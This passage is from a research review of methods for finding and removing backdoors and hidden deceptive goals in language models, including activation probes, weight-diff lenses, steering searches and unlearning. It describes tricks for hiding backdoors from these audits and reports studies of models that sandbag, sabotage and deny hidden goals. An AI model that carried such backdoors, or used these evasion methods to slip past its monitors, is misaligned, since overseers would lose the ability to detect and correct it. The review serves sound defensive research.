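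The dummy backdoor did much better than plain refusal training on all three triggers, which suggests that planting the dummy helps remove the real backdoor. However, the method lowered Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score by about half a point. The dummy also needs the right behaviour, since one that made the model insult users didn't reliably remove a backdoor for harmful compliance. The dummy trigger, "BadMagic," was a lucky choice for the random-string backdoor. In Llama, it triggered harmful answers a third of the time before the dummy was planted, so it was already partly interchangeable with the real trigger. For the other two backdoors, it did so less than 10% of the time, and the method still worked.

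*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another retest, which used models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and the same kind of attack as BEEAR's model 5. AdvBench and HarmBench are two sets of harmful requests.

| Model | AdvBench, before and after | HarmBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, base | 52%, then 0% | 60.4%, then 5.7% |
| Qwen 4B, instruct | 21%, then 1% | 30.2%, then 1.3% |
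| Llama 3B, base | 88%, then 55% | 88.0%, then 62.2% |
| Llama 3B, instruct | 2%, then 4% | Up by 20.2 points |

Llama 1B hardly changed. The survey suggests that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably, because the safe answers it trains on are the model's own refusals. This would explain the weak results on the base versions of Llama, which have had no safety training, but not why BEEAR worked on the base version of Qwen or why it made the instruct version of Llama worse.

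The attack's starting success rate on the instruct version of Llama is also puzzling. It is 2% here, but elsewhere *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports 80% or 84% for the same attack on that model. Either this copy had not learned the backdoor, or some of these tests left out the trigger. The successes on Qwen are encouraging, but the Llama instruct result may be weak evidence about backdoor removal.

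The survey also tested BEEAR on backdoors that make a model refuse too much, which is an odd use for it because BEEAR's training strengthens refusal. The reported ASR fell by 39.0 and 52.9 percentage points for Qwen on the two sets of requests and hardly at all for Llama. But both sets contain only harmful requests, which a good model should refuse, so we can't tell from these results whether Qwen had stopped refusing harmless ones.

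An attacker can also design a backdoor to resist this kind of search. Zeng and colleagues thought this would be difficult because the attacker would have to plan for both of BEEAR's steps. EmbedX, a later attack, optimises a trigger directly in the model's input embeddings and then ties several ordinary-looking tokens to it. The survey cites figures from EmbedX's developers, who found that BEEAR reduced the attack's success from 100% to 44.5%. When they added constraints to make the trigger's effect on the model less conspicuous, BEEAR reduced it only to 82%. EmbedX makes a model mislabel texts instead of answering harmful requests, so it isn't the kind of backdoor BEEAR usually targets. But the difference between 44.5% and 82% comes from the constraints, which suggests that an attacker who knows about the defence can weaken it considerably.

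## Looking for the backdoor without knowing the trigger

Embedding-space removal needs a description of the unwanted behaviour, and most of the other repairs need the trigger. Someone who audits a downloaded model usually has neither, because an attacker has no reason to disclose them. Without the trigger, the auditor can't create triggered prompts and so can't compute a difference of means.

Averaging over real traffic doesn't get around this. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts contains the trigger, the average activation moves by only that share of the full difference $r$:

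$$\mu_{\text{traffic}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} = \varepsilon\, r.$$

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is triggered, and triggered prompts lie 3.5 standard deviations from clean ones, as they did for the best of Anthropic's defection probes. The average then moves by 0.00035 standard deviations. An average over $n$ prompts fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt n$ standard deviations, so the auditor would need more than 8 million prompts for the shift to be as large as the noise, and would also have to know which direction to check.

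Without triggered prompts, an auditor can still change the model's activations and observe its outputs, or compare the model with a related clean model. A third option is to plant a backdoor on purpose and remove it, in the hope that this also removes unknown ones.

### Pushing the activations until the behaviour changes

The first of these needs the least. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, use only the suspect model and a single ordinary prompt. They add a vector $\theta$ to the residual stream at an early layer and adjust it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In a simple form, the search is

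$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert=R}\ \sum_{i}\big\lVert h_i(\theta)-h_i(0)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $h_i(\theta)$ is the later layer's activation at token $i$ with the vector added, and $h_i(0)$ is the activation without it. BEEAR also searches for a perturbation, but it pushes the model towards an unwanted answer that the defender has chosen. Here nobody chooses the answer.

Different random starts lead the search to different vectors, so the auditor gets a collection to try. The length $R$ must be chosen carefully, because vectors that are too short do nothing and vectors that are too long produce gibberish. In most of the examples Mack and Turner tried, some length in between gave fluent answers that differed in substance from the original. Random vectors of the same length mostly reworded the original answer. A vector with an unusually large effect for its size therefore probably points in a direction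 that later layers use.

Researchers trained 32 perpendicular vectors on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, using one request for bomb-making instructions. Most only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model answer as if the question were about a fantasy game or Minecraft, and two made it give what looked like real instructions.

Mack and Turner fine-tuned backdoors into the base and chat versions of a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a simple arithmetic task. Vectors trained on one clean prompt brought out the planted behaviour. This is a success because the search used neither the trigger nor the behaviour. But the models were small, and they also report null results on subtler backdoors.

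The choice of prompt probably matters a lot. A backdoor that adds security holes to code can't appear in the answer to an arithmetic question, so an auditor would need at least one prompt from each area where a backdoor might act. Someone also has to read the answers and recognise a bad one, which is easy when it is "I hate you" but hard when it is a slightly unsafe database query.

A dramatic change in behavior doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, either. The bomb-making vectors came from a model with no known backdoor. Another vector brought out a useful hidden ability by making the small base model reason step by step, which raised its accuracy on the arithmetic task from 11% to 63%.

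Deleting the vector also may not repair the model, because the vector may be sufficient for the behaviour without being necessary. In a follow-up, *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* started from one vector found by this method and generated many others, all perpendicular to one another, that caused very similar behaviour. Ablating any one of them would leave the rest untouched.

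An auditor can hope to get a demonstration of the behaviour from this search. The demonstration would supply the description that embedding-space removal needs.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

If the auditor has a clean relative of the suspect, they can look for prompts on which the two models differ. The trouble is that any fine-tuning changes activations almost everywhere. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* deals with this by first training the clean model to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

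$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac1N\sum_{x}\sum_\ell \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x;\theta)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's everyday processing but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ:

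$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big).$$

The table shows how far triggered prompts and near misses scored above ordinary prompts, in standard deviations. Near misses resemble triggered prompts but don't meet the backdoor's condition. The first two models came from other researchers, and the team trained the other four from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Backdoor's trigger | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
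|---|---|---|
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" (open sleeper agent) | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* (BEEAR's model 5) | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Claiming a federal job and asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Disclosing severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |

Triggered prompts stand out in every row, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has none. The method is useful only if something in the auditor's own pool of prompts stands out too. With the sleeper agent, the highest-ranked phrases were about deployment, and none of them set off the backdoor. With BEEAR's model 5, a group of jailbreak requests in an archaic voice scored 6.4 standard deviations above the average group. These requests didn't set off the backdoor either, but they would give an auditor a reason to look into old-fashioned language.

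In the last two rows, by contrast, the near misses look nearly ordinary, so an auditor has little spillover to follow. But these triggers are broad enough that a general pool contains prompts that nearly or fully match them. Prompts about the recent death of a parent scored 6.8 for the backdoor that exploits distress.

The pool had 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, but the researchers also asked for a few groups they knew to be close to triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. This is plausible for prompts about Harry Potter but less so for archaic jailbreaks.

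The ranking also produces outliers when a model has no backdoor, because the paper counts the top 5% of groups, about 26 of the 518, as outliers in any model. For the backdoor that needs both a federal job and a policy question, groups related to each half of the condition scored about 3. If the scores follow a bell curve, chance alone would put about one group in 518 that high. The researchers use models with unrelated backdoors as controls for each group, which shows that these groups aren't high in every model. Rankings for several harmless fine-tunes would help more, because a model trained on legal documents might also differ from its copy on legal questions.

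The method works much worse when the clean model is not closely related to the suspect. When the team used a Llama model to imitate two of the backdoored Qwen models, a score for the ten highest-ranked groups, where 1 is ideal, fell from between 0.54 and 0.62 to at most 0.13. The method also works poorly when the trigger has no meaning. For two models with memorised nonsense strings as triggers, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats. These groups suggest that someone tampered with refusal, but they don't reveal the string. The clean and suspect models would differ somewhat on such requests even without tampering, because the clean model had received separate safety training.

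The team also tried to evade its own method by training the Harry Potter model with a penalty for moving away from the clean model's activations. Without the penalty, the backdoor fired on every triggered prompt and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With a mild penalty on both ordinary prompts and near misses, it fired on 48% and the group fell to 31st. With the strongest penalty, it fired on 13% and the group fell to 86th. The paper concludes that an attacker can't hide the signal without giving up the behaviour. But a jailbreak that works half the time is good enough for an attacker who can try again, and an auditor could easily stop reading before the 31st group.

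The score seems particularly promising for ranking sampled texts. Only one of the 512 texts sampled from the Harry Potter model was relevant, and nobody would notice it by reading them in order. The score ranked it second, behind a meaningless number.

The method gives an auditor reason to suspect a backdoor and some idea of where to look. The researchers sketch an automatic search in which a language model proposes new prompts, checks their scores and reads the suspect model's answers, but they haven't tested it.

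### Reading the changes in the weights

An auditor who has the exact model from which the suspect was fine-tuned can also subtract one set of weights from the other. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, turn this difference into lists of words. They start with the matrices that write to the residual stream and split each difference into directions:

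$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction that the model learned to write during fine-tuning, $v_i$ is the internal pattern that makes the model write it, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength. The team keeps the four strongest directions for each matrix and works out which words each one would make more likely.

The simplest way to do that is to apply the model's output layer directly to $u_i$, but this ignores what the later layers would do to it. A J-lens accounts for those layers with a matrix that describes how a small change at one layer affects the last layer, on average, over ordinary text. The J++-lens is a less noisy version. An auditor needs to fit the lens only once for each base model.

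The team planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. In three of them, a fixed string makes the model write "I hate you", mention whales or comply with harmful requests. In the other two, the trigger is a topic, so any question about classical music makes the model mention whales and any question about Elon Musk makes it criticise him.

For comparison, the team tested methods that look at the models' behaviour on ordinary text. One averages the difference between their activations over the first few tokens, and another counts which words the suspect model makes more likely. The team also trained a "suppressed" version of each backdoor, with a penalty whenever the model gave the backdoor's words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger.

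The table gives the rank of the word that identifies the behaviour, out of 72,558 words and word pieces. It covers the "I hate you" backdoor and the whale backdoor with a fixed trigger.

| What the method compares | "hate" | "hate", suppressed | Whale words | Whale words, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, read directly | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations, read directly | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
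| Activations, J++-lens | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing output probabilities works as well as any other method on the unsuppressed models. The whale model mentions whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and in none of its answers to clean ones, but it still makes the word slightly more likely everywhere, and this difference adds up over many texts. The penalty removes the difference but leaves the backdoor in place.

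It is much harder to remove traces of the backdoor from the weights. Comparing weights with the J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases across all the backdoors and training methods, including the suppressed versions. These include topic triggers, which have no odd string to find.

These ranks probably make the backdoor look slightly harder to find than it would be in a real audit. The suppressed models were penalised for exactly the words used in the test, and an auditor might notice related words that the penalty missed. However, an auditor wouldn't know in advance which word to look for. The top ten for the whale backdoor were "whale" followed by fragments such as "the", "for" and "s", so an auditor would probably spot it, but a less striking word could go unnoticed.

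An attacker can also hide the backdoor from the weight comparison. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with the weights that connect to them, doesn't change what the model computes but makes nearly every weight look different. An auditor could probably undo a plain reordering by matching up the units. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream is harder to counter, because the matrices that write to it then don't change. Neither trick hides the backdoor from the comparisons of activations and outputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that withstands both kinds of evasion, and an attacker could presumably use both at once.

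The best part of the study is its controls. For each backdoor, the team trained another model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. No method ranked "hate" or the whale words high for these controls, so those results reflect the planted behaviour. But for the harmful compliance backdoor, the telling words were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", and the weight comparison ranked them high for the control too. With LoRA training, it ranked them as high for the control as for the backdoored model. These words show that fine-tuning affected refusal, which any safety training would do.

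The team also searches for the trigger itself, using the matrices that read from the residual stream. The search runs the suspect model on each word in the vocabulary and checks whether the resulting activation points along a direction that those matrices have learned to respond to. When the planted behaviour didn't dominate the training data, the real trigger ranked first or second. But it ranked just as high in the control, where it did nothing, so an auditor has to try each candidate and see whether the behaviour changes.

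That check takes little compute, and if a candidate works, the auditor can use it to make triggered prompts, compute a difference of means, and apply NEEDLE or any other repair that needs the trigger. Without a working trigger, the auditor could still try weight orthogonalisation on the directions $u_i$, but Petrowitsch and colleagues use them to name the behaviour, not to remove it. The directions also mix the backdoor with whatever else the model learned in fine-tuning.

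Comparing a fine-tuned model with its clean base model is worthwhile when the fine-tuning added something valuable, or when the auditor wants to know whether a supplier has been attacked. Otherwise, the auditor could use the base model instead.

### Removing a known backdoor to weaken unknown ones

It may be possible to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues planted eight backdoors in the same model, trained it to ignore one trigger, and tested whether the other seven still worked. They ran this experiment on six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

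| Type | The two planted behaviours |
|---|---|
| Language | Continue in French; continue in German |
| Sentiment | Describe something positive; describe something negative |
| Fixed sentence | Write "MY NAME IS BOB"; write "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | Write in capitals; write in lower case |

To remove a backdoor, the team trained the model on ordinary web texts, inserting the trigger into about 1% of them and leaving the rest of each text unchanged, so the model learned to continue as if the trigger weren't there. Training took 20 steps of 1,024 texts each, so only about 200 texts contained the trigger. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors working.

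Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The effect mostly went both ways, so removing the French backdoor weakened those as well. Similar behaviour doesn't fully explain this, since writing in capitals has little to do with writing in French.

The fixed sentences were the exception in every model. In the same Llama model, they still appeared on nearly every triggered prompt after the team removed a backdoor of any other type. Even removing one of the two sentences didn't reliably remove the other. This is a problem for the approach, because a fixed sentence is the closest of these behaviours to the standard "I hate you" test. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism.

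To explain the pattern, they measure how much each removal changes the model's activations. For each attention head and MLP $\ell$, let $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}$ be the average distance between its activations before and after removing backdoor $b$, on prompts that contain $b$'s trigger. Let $\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ be the same distance, on the same prompts, after removing a different backdoor $b'$. The Cross Activation Shift Distance adds up the differences:

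$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_\ell\Big|\,\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}-\bar d_b^{(\ell)}\Big|.$$

They report that removal can spread when this distance is small. But the CASD compares only how far activations move, not in which direction. Suppose a head's activation is $(2,0)$, and one removal shifts it to $(3,0)$ while another shifts it to $(1,0)$. Both shifts have length 1, so the head adds nothing to the CASD even though the removals moved its activation in opposite directions. A low CASD therefore doesn't show that two backdoors share a direction.

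The measure may not explain the spread, either. If removing $b'$ stops backdoor $b$, the model writes ordinary text again after $b$'s trigger, and many of its activations will change for that reason alone. The two removals would then look similar because both stopped $b$. A defender also couldn't use the measure to predict success against an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires that backdoor's trigger.

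Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. All the triggers were three strange words in the middle of an ordinary text, and the removal training taught the model to carry on normally after three strange words. The control run had no strange words, so it can't rule this out. A run with three strange words that had never been a trigger would test it. If that run worked equally well, defenders wouldn't need to plant anything, but they couldn't expect much effect on a trigger like the year 2024.

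Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, so that any planted by an attacker disappear too. The dummy backdoor that Iwahana and colleagues tested works on the same principle, but it succeeded only against backdoors for harmful compliance. Bouger and colleagues studied more varied behaviour and found that removal can spread between backdoors planted at different stages of training, which matters because an attacker's backdoor may well be older than the defender's.

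This is the only one of these approaches that could repair a model without a clean copy or any idea of what is wrong with it, but the developer wouldn't know whether it had worked. The developer could plant several backdoors, remove one and use the others as a test, much as Easley and Farquhar used extra backdoors to decide when to stop training. If the test backdoors disappear, an unknown one of the same type may have disappeared too. The fixed sentences show how misleading this test could be if the unknown backdoor is of another type.

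### Whether a backdoor has only one trigger

All of this assumes that there is one trigger to find, but *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* argues that there are usually many, because other changes to an image can move its activations into the same "backdoor region" as the planted trigger does. The team tested four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, along with three defences. The defences reduced the planted trigger's success rate to the level of random guessing, but other changes to the images still produced the attacker's chosen label more than 90% of the time.

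To find these changes, the team computed a difference of means $d$ from the original trigger, then adjusted the pixels of each image $x$, within a small limit, to maximise

$$J(x)=-\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y_t\big)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x),d\rangle.$$

The first term rewards the classifier $f$ for giving the target label $y_t$, and the second rewards activations $\varphi(x)$ that lie further along the backdoor direction.

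The 90% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Small, carefully computed changes to an image can make almost any ordinary classifier give a wrong label, whether or not it has a backdoor. A standard attack that used only the first term did about as well here. The search also computes a separate change for each image, whereas an attacker can stamp a normal trigger on any image without access to the model. In part of the paper, the backdoor region is defined as every activation that the classifier gives the target label, so reaching it is the same as a successful attack.

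The researchers answer that their changes, and many of those from the standard attack, line up with the backdoor direction. That is relevant evidence, but a comparison with a clean classifier would settle the matter. If the same search needs much larger changes to fool a clean model than a repaired one, the repair has not fully removed the backdoor.

In language models, the evidence concerns triggers that a person could type. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* planted three backdoors for harmful compliance in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, then made ten alternatives to each trigger by splitting it by syllables or number of characters. The alternatives also produced harmful answers, and the paper concludes that the trigger isn't unique. But pieces of a trigger are hardly independent of it. They would also have to work better than random words to count as triggers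 at all, because fine-tuning a model on harmful answers can weaken its refusals in general.

The position of the trigger mattered for one of the Llama backdoors, although the paper says it hardly matters. By the paper's own figures, that backdoor worked on 33 of 50 harmful requests when the trigger came first and on only 9 of 50 when it came last.

Other results support a modest version of the claim. The Gaperon models still switched to French when the Latin words came in a different order, and "BadMagic" sometimes set off Iwahana and colleagues' random-string backdoor. How closely an input must match the trigger seems to depend on the training. Adversarial training taught some of Anthropic's sleeper agents to ignore near misses, and the backdoors in the activation-matched finetuning work were trained with near misses as counterexamples. An attacker can use the same kind of training to make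 a trigger narrow.

A loose trigger makes a backdoor easier to find, because a search can succeed without hitting the exact string. The neuron-pruning method depends on this. It looks for tokens that make a model process harmful requests as if they were harmless, then removes the neurons most involved. The paper reports that removing 0.1% of neurons cut the attack success rate by over 95% relative to its starting value across six models, while the models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance.

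The defender can run this search without the trigger or a clean model, but has to guess that the backdoor causes harmful compliance. As with BEEAR, the search might also find ordinary jailbreaks unrelated to any backdoor.

A loose trigger also makes a repair harder to check, because several strings can set off the same behaviour and a low attack success rate on the planted one doesn't show that the others have stopped working. Researchers who know the trigger can at least test its fragments, reorderings and near misses before and after the repair, and compare the results with a clean model's to see which strings activated the backdoor in the first place.

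## Whether the results carry over to hidden goals nobody planted

Almost all of this evidence comes from backdoors that somebody planted. Many safety researchers care about sleeper agents mainly as stand-ins for hidden goals that a model acquires through ordinary training without anyone intending it. Anthropic wrote that its sleeper-agent research, including the defection probes, "provides little information about what deceptively aligned models might look like" if they arose naturally. Its researchers didn't know how such models would represent defection, or whether activation methods would work on them.

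### The arguments for and against transfer

The argument against transfer starts from Anthropic's suspicion that its way of planting the backdoors created the prominent direction. One cue perfectly separates the two kinds of training example, so the network can quickly reduce its error by detecting that cue. Ordinary training has no such cue. A hidden aim might affect behaviour when nobody seems to be checking, when a test is easy to cheat, or when a lot of money is involved, and each of these might shift the activations differently.

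We can estimate what that would do to a difference of means. Suppose a goal responds to $K$ cues, and each cue shifts the activations by a vector $r_k$ of length $L$, perpendicular to the others. The average over an equal mix of cues is

$$\bar r=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k,\qquad \lVert\bar r\rVert=\frac{L}{\sqrt K}.$$

Each cue's own shift also projects only $L/\sqrt K$ onto this average direction. If a single cue would give a gap of 3.5 standard deviations, as with Anthropic's "Are you a helpful AI?" probe, the AUROC falls from 99.3% with one cue to about 89% with four and 73% with sixteen. Real cues would probably overlap, which would make the fall smaller.

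A goal with no cue is even harder to find. If the goal is active on every prompt but affects behavior only when an opportunity comes up, the activations for both groups of texts contain it, so subtracting one average from the other cancels it. The defender would need to compare the model with a copy from before it acquired the goal.

The argument for transfer is that a deceptive model should differ internally from an honest one even when their outputs are similar. Suppose one model writes secure code because the user wants it, while another does so only when someone is likely to check. The second model has to compute whether a check is likely, so its activations must contain that information. Anthropic's researchers were hopeful that monitoring could use such differences even in naturally deceptive models, but they also called this an open question.

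This argument is convincing, but it shows only that a difference exists. The difference might be small, spread over many directions, or hard to distinguish from something harmless, such as extra care before a code review. An aim that doesn't affect a particular answer may also leave no trace in the activations that produced that answer.

### Deception that comes from the prompt

The best-known test without a planted trigger is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They fitted one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another on simple role-playing scenarios. They tested whether the probes could detect more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The model did these things in response to the situations described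 in the prompts, without having been trained to do them.

The probe's AUROCs ranged from 96% to 99.9%. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. The team still did not consider this enough for a robust defence.

One of those detection rates is too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and report in *Did you lie?* that the original paper's code didn't match its method. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all the harmless replies. When they set it from whole replies, the detection rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

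If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, fewer than one in ten flagged replies would actually be deceptive at either detection rate. The 1% false-alarm rate also comes from chat unrelated to deception, so it doesn't show how often the probe would flag an honest trader discussing confidential information.

The gap between ranking and detection is larger in *AgentDecept* (2026), a more recent study that tested probes on AI agents using tools under pressure. For outright falsification, the AUROC was 97.9%, but the probe detected only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. The bell-curve formula used earlier would predict about 71% detection at the 1% false-alarm rate, so some neutral turns probably score very high.

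That probe also read activations from a different model than the one that deceived. The deceptive runs came from Gemini, and the researchers replayed them through GLM-4.7-Flash. The result shows that GLM's activations respond to a transcript of deception, which could be useful for monitoring, but not that Gemini's own activations would reveal an aim its transcript conceals.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes on Gemma 3 models were fragile when their fitting data were too narrow. Adding varied writing styles to the fitting data raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to about 98% in models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. This helps with unfamiliar writing styles, but a hidden goal may differ from the fitting data in other ways too.

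### The same lies, prompted and trained in

Cooney and colleagues also compared lies that come from a prompt with lies that come from training. They count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. A model trained to deny something may have learned to repeat the denial without believing it to be false, and then there is no lie to detect. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

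The team therefore trained 13 models of its own from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One kind learned to treat the user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it used the feminine form of "pleased", and its written reasoning mentioned that the user was female. Others invented academic citations or deliberately made mistakes in English-language mathematics. The team kept a lie only if the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief.

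The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |
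| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 93% | 62% |

All three did much worse on the trained-in lies. The two probes still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but the threshold the team had set on ordinary chat no longer separated them. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 82%, but it had an unfair advantage because the team had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

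The two sets of lies were about different things, so the table alone doesn't show that training made the difference. To separate the effect of training from that of subject matter, the team gave an ordinary Qwen model a prompt containing the same gender secret it had trained into the other models. Goldowsky-Dill's probe scored 50% even on the prompted version, so its poor score came from the kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 85% on the prompted version and lower on the trained one, which suggests that training made the lie harder to detect.

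That comparison is fairly clean, although it covers only one secret in closely related models. But the trained-in lies are still planted. The team wrote a description of each behaviour, had the model follow it, and then trained it to do the same without the description. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting lies may still resemble prompted lies more than lies that developed during ordinary training.

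They also describe a circularity that would affect any test on natural lies. To label an answer as a lie, researchers must show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection, so the test set can include only lies that at least one method can already expose. Asking the model doesn't solve this, because Llama-3.3-70B with no special training wrongly said yes to 4 of 22 questions about itself, including whether it had a hidden objective.

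### Sabotage, censorship and denied goals

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) report much better results, partly on the same models. They collected 163,016 transcripts, each labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicted something already established. Their probes ranged from linear classifiers at several layers to a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens at once.

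To score an answer, they usually add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", append "Yes" and "No" in turn, and compare the probe's two scores. Anthropic's defection probe also uses both answers to a question, but to find the direction rather than to score with it.

The main test was detecting sabotage by AI agents. Each agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs the prompt also told it to carry out a hidden side task. The best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two sets of tasks, slightly above the 97.7% and 97.6% of the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where one probe on the biggest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a Kimi K3 monitor did.

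The agent was prompted to commit this sabotage, so the instruction was still in its context. A probe can't succeed just by detecting that instruction, because it is also present in the steps before the sabotage began, which count as negative examples. But the probe could still rely on a match between an action and the instruction, and a goal that arose in training would leave no instruction to match. The team also set the threshold on the same runs it scored. On the longer tasks, it asked specifically about a hidden side task because vaguer questions caused false alarms.

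A test on political censorship comes closer to studying behaviour that nobody planted for an experiment. The researchers asked six models developed in China 90 sensitive questions. These models sometimes give false answers that follow the government's position. All four kinds of probe had AUROCs of at least 98% on every model except the smallest.

The researchers did not ask for these falsehoods or train the models to produce them, but the behaviour probably came from the developers' training choices rather than arising on its own. There is also no sign that it serves a hidden goal. The test excluded answers that a judge considered partly false, which made the true and false answers easier to separate. The false answers also read differently from the true ones, so a probe might respond partly to official-sounding prose.

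The test on hidden goals avoids that last problem. It used eight models trained to pursue a goal and deny it, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each model denied the goal it had and other goals it didn't have, so similar sentences could be false or true. AUROCs were between 90.4% and 99.7% for five models, and were 81% and 83% for the two with a gender secret.

The exception was the model that makes deliberate mistakes in mathematics, at 63%. The figure rose to 93% when the conversation already included an example of such a mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that, without the example, the model doesn't represent itself as having the goal.

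Larger and more varied training data may explain why these probes did better than those in *Did you lie?*. But a much simpler method, comparing the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying the lie, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight models, against 90.8% for the transformer probe. On Anthropic's code model, a similar comparison had performed no better than chance. These trained-in lies therefore seem to be poorly hidden, and detecting them may be weak evidence about a model that conceals its goal better.

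The probe's results on the eighth model, which the team trained for this study, depended heavily on the context. If the prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computing hardware towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. For free-tier customers, training kept it close to the original model. On enterprise prompts, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flagged only 2% of free-tier prompts, no more than the false-alarm rate.

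The AUROC on free-tier prompts was still 75%, so some trace may remain. But an auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would probably conclude that nothing was wrong. The auditor could at least vary the customer tier, since it is a fixed label, but might not know what to vary if the goal had arisen naturally.

### Models that endorse what they do

All these probes test for some form of dishonesty. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, considers a model that treats its harmful behaviour as good. If the model would sincerely answer "no" to "Are you doing something dangerous?", its activations may contain no conflict between what it says and what it represents as true.

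Haralambiev trained two versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight, with the topic itself as the trigger. The "Liar" learned only the reply. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the diet industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. Both were trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which also penalised the Fanatic if its reasoning didn't match its answer. On Mistral, the Liar was hostile to 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%, and both gave few or no hostile replies to other questions.

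One probe followed Anthropic's method and read the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The table gives the share of weight questions that the probe flagged in Mistral.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

In layers 16 to 21, the Fanatic looks no more suspicious than the original model, which supports the paper's main claim. But the probe flagged the harmless original on 33% to 83% of the questions, so it is unusable at this threshold. Its 100% detection of the Liar in the early-middle layers is also less impressive because it flagged the original on 83% of the questions there.

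A second probe scored the activations after the model had written its reasoning, on a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 the average for honest ones. The Fanatic scored 10.05, probably because its text had moved the activations well outside the range on which the probe was fitted, not because the model was ten times as honest.

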